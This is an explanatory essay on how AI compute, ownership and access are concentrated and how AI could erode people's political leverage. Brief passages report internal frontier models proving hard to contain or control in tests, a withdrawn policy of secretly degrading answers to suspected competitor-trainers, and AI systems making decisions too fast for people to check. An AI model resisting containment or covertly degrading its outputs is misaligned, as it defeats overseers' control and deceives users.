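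Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. The fourfold figure is OpenAI's growth in each of 2024 and 2025, and the threefold figure is the growth of the world's total stock in 2025 alone. Two years of data for one company and one year for the world are too little to establish a trend.

Small changes to these growth rates greatly change how long the two developers' share takes to double. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's compute had grown only 2.6-fold in a year. If the two developers still quadrupled their compute each year, their share would double in about a year and seven months instead of two and a half years. If they only tripled it, doubling would take almost five years. The latest spending figures do not show which rate is closer to the truth. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A dollar usually buys about 30% more computing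 power each year as chips improve, which would make their compute grow faster than their spending. In 2026, however, chip rents rose by about 30%, which could cancel the improvement.

A chip shortage is the most obvious thing that could stop the projection. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build, because new factories take years. As long as OpenAI and Anthropic are small relative to the market, they can still grow by taking a larger share of each year's chips, but not once they use most of them.

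Money would also become a constraint. Epoch AI expects the world's capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If the leading developers already had most of the compute and still wanted to quadruple it each year, that spending would have to more than double annually, even as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Long before that, the two companies would have to outbid customers with long contracts and persuade Google and Meta to give up chips they want for their own models.

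Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the available AI compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He expects the two companies to be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. Since each new generation of chips does three to five times as much work per watt as the last, half of the new chips could outperform everything built before them. Who buys the newest chips therefore matters, as well as who has the largest stock. Patel's forecast assumes, though, that the industry can add 50 gigawatts in 2027 and 70 in 2028, which the chip shortage makes doubtful.

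### The split between countries

Estimates of the American share of the world's AI compute differ considerably, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's current estimate, from October 2026, is that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Geopolitics of AI* bases this estimate on customs records, which works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips must cross a border before use.

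The American share is still growing. The United States accounted for 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because of export controls and its reliance on weaker chips.

About 70% of the most compute-intensive language models of recent years came from the United States, according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. That is close to the American share of compute, but the two figures can differ because a developer can train a model on chips in another country.

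Seven American companies (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI) owned nearly four-fifths of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of their data centres are in other countries, such as Ireland and Malaysia, so counting compute by owner gives a different result from counting it by location. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents raises their share to nearly 9%, close to the figure from customs records. Neither count includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American law generally allows.

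Counting data centres exaggerates the American lead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. But many data centres do no AI work, and those that do differ enormously in size. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China has three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres built or under construction.

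People in most other democracies therefore depend on compute that their elected governments have little control over. Some of those governments are trying to change this by promoting "sovereign AI", Nvidia's name for projects that give a country its own AI capacity. These projects made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, with customers mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Private companies usually own the projects, however, so they spread compute between countries more than they bring it under public control.

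### Founders with most of the votes

Companies own the compute, but particular people decide what the companies do, and they often don't need to own most of the shares to do so. Meta has a class of shares with ten votes each, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds nearly all of them. According to Meta's 2025 proxy statement to shareholders, he had about 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares. Most of Meta's other shareholders have repeatedly voted to end this arrangement and lost.

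Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a similar structure. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together had slightly more than half of the votes in 2025, though neither had a majority alone and neither was chief executive. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute. If Page and Brin agree, three people can therefore choose the directors of the companies that own this share.

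Musk's position at SpaceX is stronger than Page's or Brin's at Alphabet. Before the merger with xAI, Musk held roughly 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of the votes, and was also chief executive. At Oracle, the founder Larry Ellison owns about 40% of the shares, which is usually enough to win a vote when many small shareholders don't take part. Microsoft and Amazon have no shareholder close to a majority. Their chief executives answer to boards that investors could in principle replace, and the largest investors are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock.

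A founder with a majority of the votes can replace directors, refuse a takeover and ignore other shareholders who want higher profits or more caution. The founder is still bound by contracts and the law, engineers can resign, and lenders can demand their money. But the other shareholders can't vote the founder out for leading badly, and in most companies that vote is one of the few checks that don't depend on a government.

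### Boards, trusts and foreign governments

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to separate control from ownership to stop investors from putting profit before the companies' stated missions. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the for-profit company and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, which gives it far more formal control than Microsoft despite its slightly smaller stake.

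Formal control over an AI developer can fail in practice. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which offered to hire them, and within five days Altman was back and most of the old board was gone. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but OpenAI's value depended on employees who could leave and on compute that Microsoft could withhold.

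Anthropic gives the right to elect a majority of its board to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. A large enough majority of shareholders can change these rules without the trustees' consent. This protects investors if the trust goes badly wrong, but it also lets them overrule trustees they merely disagree with. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no votes or board seat. It probably has more influence than this suggests, because it supplies compute that Anthropic cannot easily replace.

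Foreign governments have invested too. MGX, a fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in xAI and Anthropic. These minority stakes don't let either state direct the companies, but the need for further investment could still give investors influence. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars every year has few possible investors and good reason not to offend them. In a 2025 memo to staff that *Wired* published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the prospect of more money could give Gulf states some soft power over the company, but he favoured seeking the money anyway.

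### Who gets the profits

Share ownership matters mainly because it affects who gets rich from AI. In the United States, the richest 1% of households held about half of all household-owned corporate shares and mutual funds in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts. The richest 10% held nearly 90%, and the poorer half held about 1%. If AI companies' profits grow quickly while wages do not, most of the gains will go to people who are already wealthy, and some of them will spend part of those gains on politics.

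These figures somewhat overstate the inequality because they leave out shares in workplace pension accounts, which are more evenly spread. More than half of American families own some shares, counting those in pension accounts. But the typical family owns few, and in 2025 ordinary savers could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic on the stock market.

Even a saver with a large pension has almost no say in what AI companies do, because the pension fund or index fund usually casts the votes. At Meta, those votes cannot outnumber Zuckerberg's. If the government bought all of Alphabet's ordinary shares and gave every household an equal number, the profits would be spread much more widely, but Page and Brin could still choose the board. Transferring their special shares to a public trust would change who controls a quarter of the world's AI compute but leave nearly all of the wealth with its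 current owners.

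## Who can rent compute or use the best models?

Anyone who does not own AI chips has to rent them or use a model that runs on somebody else's. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of renting an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Many customers could not find chips at all. On-demand capacity, which customers rent by the hour without a long commitment, had sold out for every type of chip.

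SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers about contract prices each month and checks the answers against actual transactions. Advertised prices are a poorer guide because most customers negotiate privately. The firm also sells price data and arranges some rentals itself, so it has an interest in the market it describes.

The increase came after years of falling prices. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a typical range of $2.70 to $3.40 an hour for one-year contracts in early 2023, and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. Prices rose as demand from agents, open-weight models and video generators grew quickly, and as rising memory prices led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new servers. Many in the industry had expected old chips to keep getting cheaper as Nvidia delivered faster ones.

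In mid-October 2026, an H100 actually rented for $2.74 an hour at smaller cloud companies, though the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). By early December, short-term and long-term rents seemed to be moving in opposite directions. The hourly price of the B200, a faster successor to the H100, had risen in three months from $5.52 to $6.62 in SemiAnalysis's index and from $6.38 to $8.92 in that of Ornn, another data company, according to Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026). But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and Faisal's *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (2026) cites a 30% to 40% drop in the price of some long-term leases within a few weeks.

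These reports can all be right, because short-term rents depend on how scarce chips are today and long-term rents on how scarce people expect them to be. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some firms were paying more than the current rate to secure chips for the future. By December, buyers seem to have become less worried about running short. That should eventually help small customers, but large ones can also rent spare capacity, as Anthropic did from SpaceX.

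### What $100,000 buys

At $2.35 an hour, $100,000 rents about 42,600 GPU-hours, or five H100s for almost a year. At the October 2025 price, it would have rented nearly seven. A standard server holds eight, so $100,000 would not rent a full server for a year at either price.

At 30% utilisation, 42,600 GPU-hours provide about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP. That is a seventh of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and less than one two-thousandth of the 10²⁶ FLOP run that would cost $220 million. A university group or charity with $100,000 therefore cannot come close to training a frontier model, but it can still adapt an open-weight model or run many experiments on small models.

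A renter also has to find a provider with chips available. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out, and most said none would become available soon. At the March price, renting 64 H100s for a year cost about $1.3 million, and providers typically want a quarter of that in advance.

Large customers get chips first because cloud companies prefer their contracts. A frontier developer may sign for four or five years and take 50 or 100 megawatts at once, enough to power about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The cloud company then has to find and serve one customer instead of dozens. It can borrow against the contract to buy the chips, with repayments that end when the contract does. It also no longer has to worry that rents will fall. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract and passes the chips on to the developer,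 so that the lender can rely on the hyperscaler's credit.

Everyone else competes for the remaining compute. By early 2026, customers had booked all the new capacity due before August or September. Frontier developers also renewed their contracts for old H100s, which kept those chips off the market, and some of the bigger AI cloud companies stopped renting out single servers. A small customer could offer the full market price and still lose the capacity to a bigger one.

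### Universities

The gap between companies and universities is older than the chip shortage. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and compared AI with other fields after 2012, when researchers discovered how well large neural networks learn on graphics chips. Big technology companies and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence in AI research, while universities ranked 201 to 500 lost ground.

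*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that academic teams working without a company produced about 65% of large models in 2012 and about 10% by the early 2020s. By then, many academics had turned to studying and adapting models that companies had trained.

Later counts show an even smaller academic share. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index attributes nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60% in 2023. The list of notable models comes from Epoch AI, which includes a model if it is highly cited, widely used, historically important, state of the art or expensive to train. The last criterion favours companies, but universities could still get cheaper models onto the list under the other criteria, and few did.

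Training runs that were once exceptional soon become common, but this doesn't necessarily help universities catch up, because the largest runs keep growing too. The first notable model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. In a typical past year, only about three notable models used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest one, and Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 models in that range in 2030. Since one company can train several of them, the number of developers near the frontier would be smaller.

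The most direct evidence on academics' computing resources is a small survey of 50 researchers at 35 institutions, reported in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with those resources at three or lower on a scale of one to five. The paper also shows how much training a few chips can do with careful engineering. The developers of Pythia-1B, a small language model, had trained it on 64 chips in three days, or 192 chip-days. Four newer chips could do the same training in 18 days, or 72 chip-days.

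So a university can do useful research on small models, but it may be unable to check what companies claim about large ones. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that academics can be formally free to study frontier systems but lack the means. Free cloud credits help, but they can steer research towards topics that suit the company giving them. This matters for democracy because legislators and courts need AI experts who don't depend on the companies they are asked to assess.

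### Poorer countries

Few countries have much AI compute of their own. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) surveyed where the largest cloud companies offer AI chips and found that they do so in just over 30 countries. They offer none in most of Africa and South America. But a researcher in Nairobi can rent a chip in Frankfurt over the internet, so the lack of a local data centre matters less for access than for a government's ability to regulate or protect the country's supply of compute.

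The bigger obstacle is price, because a chip costs about the same everywhere while incomes vary widely. Renting one H100 for a year at $2.35 an hour costs about $20,600, which is between four and five months of Germany's economic output per person and about nine years of Kenya's. In a 2024 survey of AI practitioners in Africa by the United Nations Development Programme and Zindi, an online community of African data scientists, only 5% had the computing power they needed. Zindi's members may be more ambitious than the average programmer, but they are also the people most likely to build AI tools for local languages and needs.

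### How models have become cheaper

Most people don't need to train a model, and using one has become far cheaper. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated how fast the price per token had fallen for the cheapest model that reached a chosen score on each of several standard tests. The fitted trends ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. Even if prices fell only 5-fold a year, a task that costs $100 today would cost less than $1 in three years.

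This is the price of a fixed level of ability. Somebody who always wants the best model has to keep buying new ones, and their prices might not fall. Сизов reports that the frontier developers' token prices dropped in the summer of 2026 and then stabilised. For many purposes, though, such as explaining a tenancy agreement, last year's ability is enough, even if other people have better models.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, most of them on the free version. In May 2025, the number of users was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. A subscription to one of the leading chatbots typically costs about $20 a month. That is a lot of money in much of the world, but unlike with houses or lawyers, a wealthy person cannot get a much better chatbot by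 paying a thousand times as much.

Open-weight models limit what developers can charge for older abilities. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models took three months on average to match the best closed ones on an index that combines many tests. In its later comparison of hacking skills, the lag was six to seven months. The two results are hard to compare because they cover different skills and dates. A model can also do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use if its developer trained it with those tests in mind.

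Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compares eleven open-weight and eight closed models on a common index of intelligence. At a similar level of intelligence, the cheapest open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a closed one. A company that rents chips and runs such a model itself pays as little as $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips are always busy. If they are busy only one hour in twenty, each token costs twenty times as much, or $2.40 to $7 per million. Small users therefore do better to buy from a provider with many customers than to rent their own chips.

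People can also run models at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models that fit on a single high-end gaming card trailed frontier models by a year or less. Such a card costs a few thousand dollars, and nobody can revoke the owner's access to a model they have downloaded.

### Distillation

Distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger one's worked answers, helps explain why imitators keep up. The weaker model can learn much more this way than from reinforcement learning, which shows it only whether its own answers were right. DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, tried both methods on the same mid-sized model and tested it on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. The model solved 47% of them after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after training on solutions written by the much larger R1.

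Fine-tuning an existing model to reason better can be extremely cheap. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model from Alibaba on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. The final run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours, which would cost $16 at March 2026 prices. The resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. The $16 excludes what Alibaba and Google spent on their models, so the method spreads abilities that others have already paid to develop.

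Some of what an imitator learns seems to be superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's thought them nearly as good. But the models improved little or not at all on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover. They had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style without its knowledge. The mathematical results from DeepSeek and s1 are harder to dismiss as imitation of style, because a confident tone does not help a model get the right number.

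Distillation also depends on access to the stronger model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The developer of the stronger model can close such accounts, hide the model's reasoning or limit each customer's use. Stopping every imitator is hard while millions of people use the model, but the developer can easily prevent distillation by not releasing the model.

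### More and better agents

Two people with the same chatbot have roughly equal access to AI as long as each has to read and write every message. Agents change this because the user's time no longer limits how much work the AI does. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which access can be unequal: whether people have agents at all, how good the agents are, and how many they can run. Cheap subscriptions reduce the first inequality and, to some extent, the second, but do little about the third.

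A tenant with one cheap AI agent can answer a landlord's letter much better than a tenant with none. But a landlord with thousands of flats can assign an agent to every tenancy to look for breaches all year, and use the best model for any case that goes to court. Legal help costs the tenant far less than it did before AI, though whether he is better off overall depends on how much the landlord gains from the additional agents.

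Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that agents could make society more equal by giving everyone the kind of help that only the rich can afford now. They worry mainly about situations where agents compete directly, such as negotiations. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain as buyers and sellers of consumer products, and stronger models got better deals from weaker ones. In a contest like this, having a better agent doesn't help much if the other side's agent has improved as well.

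Spending more on a single task brings diminishing returns. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, in its cheaper setting, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. A rich user who spends a hundred times more on one question may get only a slightly better answer. Money helps more when the user has many separate tasks, such as contracts to check or programs to write, because the user can pay for a separate agent to work on each one.

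Spending on AI is already very uneven. Jing Sima, a strategist at BCA Research, told the Chinese news service Yicai in July 2026 that the top 1% of users spend over $7,000 a month while the median user spends about $11, and that about 20% of customers account for 80% of use. Sima did not name a source, and the figures do not measure inequality between individuals because many of the largest users are presumably companies. They do show that a typical customer's access is very different from a heavy user's, even if both have an account with the same developer.

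Compute would limit a more equal distribution too. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. If about 8 billion people shared them equally, there would be one agent for every 50 to 250 people, and each person would get 6 to 30 minutes a day. With efficient open-weight models, the same memory could run billions of agents, perhaps enough for everyone to have one all the time. So the optimists are right about useful agents, provided that small models are good enough. But there would not be enough of the best agents for everyone, and as long as developers sell to the highest bidder, the people who can pay least will usually go without.

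### Use by income and country

AI use tends to rise with income. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people. The ratio was 4.6 for Singapore, about 0.25 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Across countries, 1% higher income per person was associated with about 0.7% more use per person. Claude is more popular with programmers than with the general public, so these figures probably exaggerate the gap in overall AI use.

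Microsoft estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries and 14.1% in poorer ones used generative AI of any kind in the second half of 2025. The estimates are based on activity on Microsoft devices, adjusted for differences in market share and internet access. Both shares had grown since the first half of the year, but the gap had widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. This is compatible with the faster growth that Chatterji and colleagues found in poor countries. If use doubles from 2% to 4% in one country and rises from 30% to 36% in another, it grows faster in the first, but the gap widens from 28 to 32 points.

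Within rich countries, the divide partly follows education. In an early 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, about half of American university graduates had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of adults who had not studied beyond high school. Almost all of them could have used the free version, so cost cannot explain most of the difference. Some people had no use for a chatbot at work, some distrusted it and others had never tried it, so cheaper models alone will not lead these people to use one.

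### Models that money cannot buy

Some models are unavailable even to rich customers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and about 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals could have used the model to break into computers through the same flaws, so Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to fix them.

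This is a good reason for a delay. Everyone who uses a web browser benefits when its maker repairs it, including people who will never have access to Mythos. It is a weaker reason to keep a model restricted once the repairs are done, or to withhold it from researchers with harmless uses for it. Anthropic also had to choose the defenders, and most of the partners it named were large American companies. A hospital or government elsewhere had to hope that those companies would repair the software it used.

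The computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski objects to companies making such choices. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), he criticised a different decision by Anthropic, a policy that allowed it to make a model's answers worse, without telling the user, if the user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers protested, but for Konwinski the real problem was that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He fears that a handful of firms will decide who may work at the frontier and what research they may do there.

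The objection applies more strongly to the secret policy than to Mythos. A customer who unknowingly gets a worse answer cannot complain or go elsewhere, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in hindering its competitors. Anthropic announced the restrictions on Mythos and gave reasons that outsiders could dispute. Businesses are also generally free to choose their customers. Selling Mythos to everyone would have been Anthropic's own decision too, and it would have affected people who had no say in it.

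Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. He argues that this makes it more important for many independent researchers to study the best models, because outsiders find mistakes that a company overlooks. His argument supports giving researchers supervised access, which a company can do without selling the model to the public. Anthropic could have kept Mythos from criminals and still let an independent body choose some of the people who tested it.

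Developers also have models they have not offered to any customer. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies' internal models are far more powerful than their public ones. According to the article, the internal models have been hard to contain or control in tests, and many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

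Withholding a model prevents outsiders from misusing it, but the model could still behave dangerously inside the company, which remains free to use it for its own research and business. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do this, the public will lose access to the best AI for reasons other than price, and the companies could gain a lead that nobody outside can measure.

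Open-weight models would then be further behind than they appear. The lag of six to seven months is measured from the public release of closed models. If a developer used its model internally for four months before releasing it, an open-weight model would match it ten to eleven months after the developer began using it. If the developer never releases the model, competitors cannot learn from its answers and have to work out how to match its abilities on their own.

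## How could AI weaken people's power to act together?

People can lose leverage even if everyone has the best AI, because employers who no longer need their work have little to fear from a strike. Several economists and AI researchers have examined how this loss of leverage could spread from workplaces to whole political systems. They disagree about who would end up with power, but all assume that governments and the wealthy share it partly because they need other people's work, taxes or military service.

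### Why the rich accept elections

Boix's condition for a lasting democracy, that the losers would rather accept defeat than impose another regime, depends on two costs. For the owners of wealth, who are usually a minority, it is roughly this:

> Owners accept elections if: expected cost of majority rule < cost of excluding the majority

Majority rule burdens the wealthy mainly through the taxes and regulations that other voters choose. Excluding those voters means rigging the vote or taking it away, and then dealing with everyone who objects.

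Suppose, using invented numbers, that democracy costs the owners 30 a year in taxes, while excluding the majority would cost them 40 in lost work and unrest. The owners accept elections because they are better off by 10. Now suppose automation keeps the factories running through a general strike, which cuts the cost of exclusion to 15. Excluding the majority would then save the owners 15 a year, even though their taxes and everyone's views on democracy are unchanged.

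AI would probably also change how much majority rule costs the owners. Greater inequality gives the majority more reason to tax the rich, which could push that cost above 30. Growth pushes it down, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has a lot. Boix also expects digital assets to be easy to move abroad, which limits how much any government can tax them. If growth and mobility reduced the cost from 30 to 10, the owners would accept elections even if exclusion cost 15, but partly because voters could no longer take much from them.

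Owners also don't decide as a group. A software billionaire and a landlord may want different governments, and an owner who tries to overturn an election risks prison while the others share the benefit. When owners lose little by excluding other people from power, they have one less reason to defend democracy, but they would need much more reason than that to attempt a coup.

### When owners no longer need workers

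Boix attributes the costs of exclusion mainly to weapons and information. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, puts more weight on people losing their work. He argues that owners, professionals and workers have always depended on one another, and that elites accepted public schools, welfare and wider voting rights partly because unrest would have stopped production. If AI and robots did both skilled and unskilled work, owners would have no material interest in whether everyone else was healthy or educated.

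Carvalho thinks such a society could be worse than feudalism. A feudal lord could not grow his own food, and he dealt every day with the steward, the clerk and the blacksmith who kept his estate going. A family with an automated car factory could convert it to make household robots, which would build the family's houses and grow its food. The family would have no employees or customers, so it would pay very little tax, because governments mostly tax wages, sales and profits.

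This is an extreme case. Even a very rich family would have to buy chips and metals from somebody, and Carvalho presents the scenario as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to prepare for. But if owners traded mainly with one another, workers would lose leverage even though no owner was self-sufficient.

AI companies could also gain leverage by threatening to cut customers off. A firm that has dismissed its accountants and rebuilt its operations around one developer's agents can't quickly go back. The developer can then raise its prices until it has taken most of the savings, which economists call a hold-up problem. It could also punish a firm it dislikes by refusing service, or by quietly supplying worse agents, which the firm would find hard to prove. Carvalho imagines the same thing happening to whole countries. If most of a country's office work ran on American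 models, the companies supplying them could launch the equivalent of a national strike, and so would have the leverage that the country's workers used to have.

The threat fails if customers have a good substitute. Carvalho, writing just after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, accepts that cheap AI that anyone can run would take away this coercive power. An open-weight model six months behind the frontier would probably be good enough for accounting, though perhaps not for defending a power grid against hackers. But cheap AI wouldn't restore workers' leverage, because employers would replace them even sooner.

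Carvalho also worries that people will stop learning the skills that make them worth hiring. In 2023, Google DeepMind's programming system went from matching the median entrant in coding competitions to beating 85% of them. A student who reads this has less reason to learn to program. If fewer students learn, the same system will beat a larger share of the next generation, and employers will have more reason to use it. People could lose leverage this way even if AI stopped improving. This is speculation so far. Carvalho himself cites studies in which AI made customer-support staff and programmers more productive, though such studies are little evidence of what future workers will bother to learn.

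### Losing power without a plot

Carvalho's story has an elite that gains from it. *Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar result without anybody wanting it. Its argument, slightly condensed, goes like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on course partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without them.
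3. AI that replaces human work and thought weakens both kinds of influence.
4. The damage spreads, because companies can use economic power to change laws and opinions, which then brings them more economic power.
5. If this goes on for long enough, people will no longer be able to influence what happens to them.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Anyone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of strangers gain from supplying one, and the buyer has money because he does something useful for others. A government that wants more tax revenue has a reason to build schools. If this kind of dependence provides much of the protection that people credit to elections, elections alone may protect them less than they think. But every modern society has had this dependence, so its contribution is hard to measure.

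The third premise rests on competition. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that does not, and governments similarly fear falling behind rival states. They might all prefer that everyone kept more people in charge, but each would be at a disadvantage if it held back alone. Eventually the owners may lose control too, as AI systems make investments that are too fast and complicated for any person to check.

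In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in money or could threaten their hold on power. AI would be like oil, a source of income that needs very few people. This could threaten even jobs where customers prefer a human. Parents, for example, will probably go on wanting human teachers, but Drago and Laine argue that a state that no longer profits from an educated workforce has less reason to fund schools.

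In a democracy, though, parents can vote for schools even if the schools don't pay for themselves. Drago and Laine list votes among the reasons the powerful care about people, and think a country probably has to be democratic to escape the curse. Their argument is therefore much stronger for dictatorships than for countries where elections still work.

### How the leverage would go

Strikes are the simplest case. Suppose a firm loses $1 million each day its staff strike. If AI can do 80% of their work, the firm loses only $200,000 a day, while the strikers lose the same wages as before and are likely to run out of money first.

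But a strike may still cost nearly the full million if the remaining 20% includes a step that everything else depends on, such as repairing the machines. The few people who can do the repairs would then have more leverage than before, and might use it only for themselves. The OpenAI employees who got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 had this kind of leverage. It would also shrink if AI took over most of a developer's research.

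A change in who pays taxes would change whom the government has to please. If wages disappeared, Carvalho expects governments to make a deal with AI companies, which would pay more tax and gain a say in how the government spends it. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norway is a thriving democracy, so a high figure alone would not show that citizens had lost power. If the majority can still vote, it may even find it easier to tax a few rich companies than to tax itself, at least in countries that have the data centres. Other countries would find this harder, because AI companies can shift their profits to tax havens.

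A government also needs people to enforce its decisions. If it recruits its soldiers and police from the population, it cannot treat that population too badly, and individual officers can refuse an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that automated forces would weaken both restraints. It is easier to choose a few hundred drone operators for their loyalty and pay them well than to do the same for an army of several hundred thousand.

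Surveillance can stop a protest before it starts, because most people join only if they expect others to. Among 100 opponents of a government, for example, ten might demonstrate whether or not anyone else did, another 30 might join if they saw ten people in the street, and the last 60 might join if they saw 40. If the police detained the first ten the night before, nobody else would turn up, so ten arrests would prevent a protest of 100 people.

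Boix explains that this used to be difficult because dictators rarely know what people really think, since their subjects have good reason to hide it, and because indiscriminate repression is expensive and creates new enemies. Digital surveillance makes it much cheaper to find the first ten. Carvalho cites research by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced unrest. Opposition movements can use digital tools too, but Boix reports little evidence that these have helped them democratise authoritarian states.

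Finally, workers may become too scattered to organise. Companies employ people directly partly because it is hard to check what outsiders are doing. If AI makes checking easier, Boix suggests, firms could buy individual tasks from self-employed people instead. By early 2021 the outsourcing company Topcoder offered around 1.5 million freelance programmers, engineers and developers. Freelancers with a dozen clients each have no common employer to strike against and may never meet one another. But if AI also made equipment cheap, many of them could own what they worked with, as town craftsmen did before the industrial revolution, and this would give them some independence even though they had lost the leverage of a strike.

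### Can elections and growth keep up?

Boix thinks a full democratic crisis in rich countries is unlikely because politicians who ignore the people AI has harmed will lose office. That gives them a reason to retrain workers, redistribute income or even block some uses of the technology. Elections then produce policies that reduce the conflict before any large group gives up on democracy, a process he calls "re-equilibration."

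Growth should help too. Boix counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, none of them in a country with an income per person above $10,000. Severe poverty, once a major source of revolutions and coups, has largely disappeared from countries above that level, and their richest citizens can pay higher taxes without much hardship.

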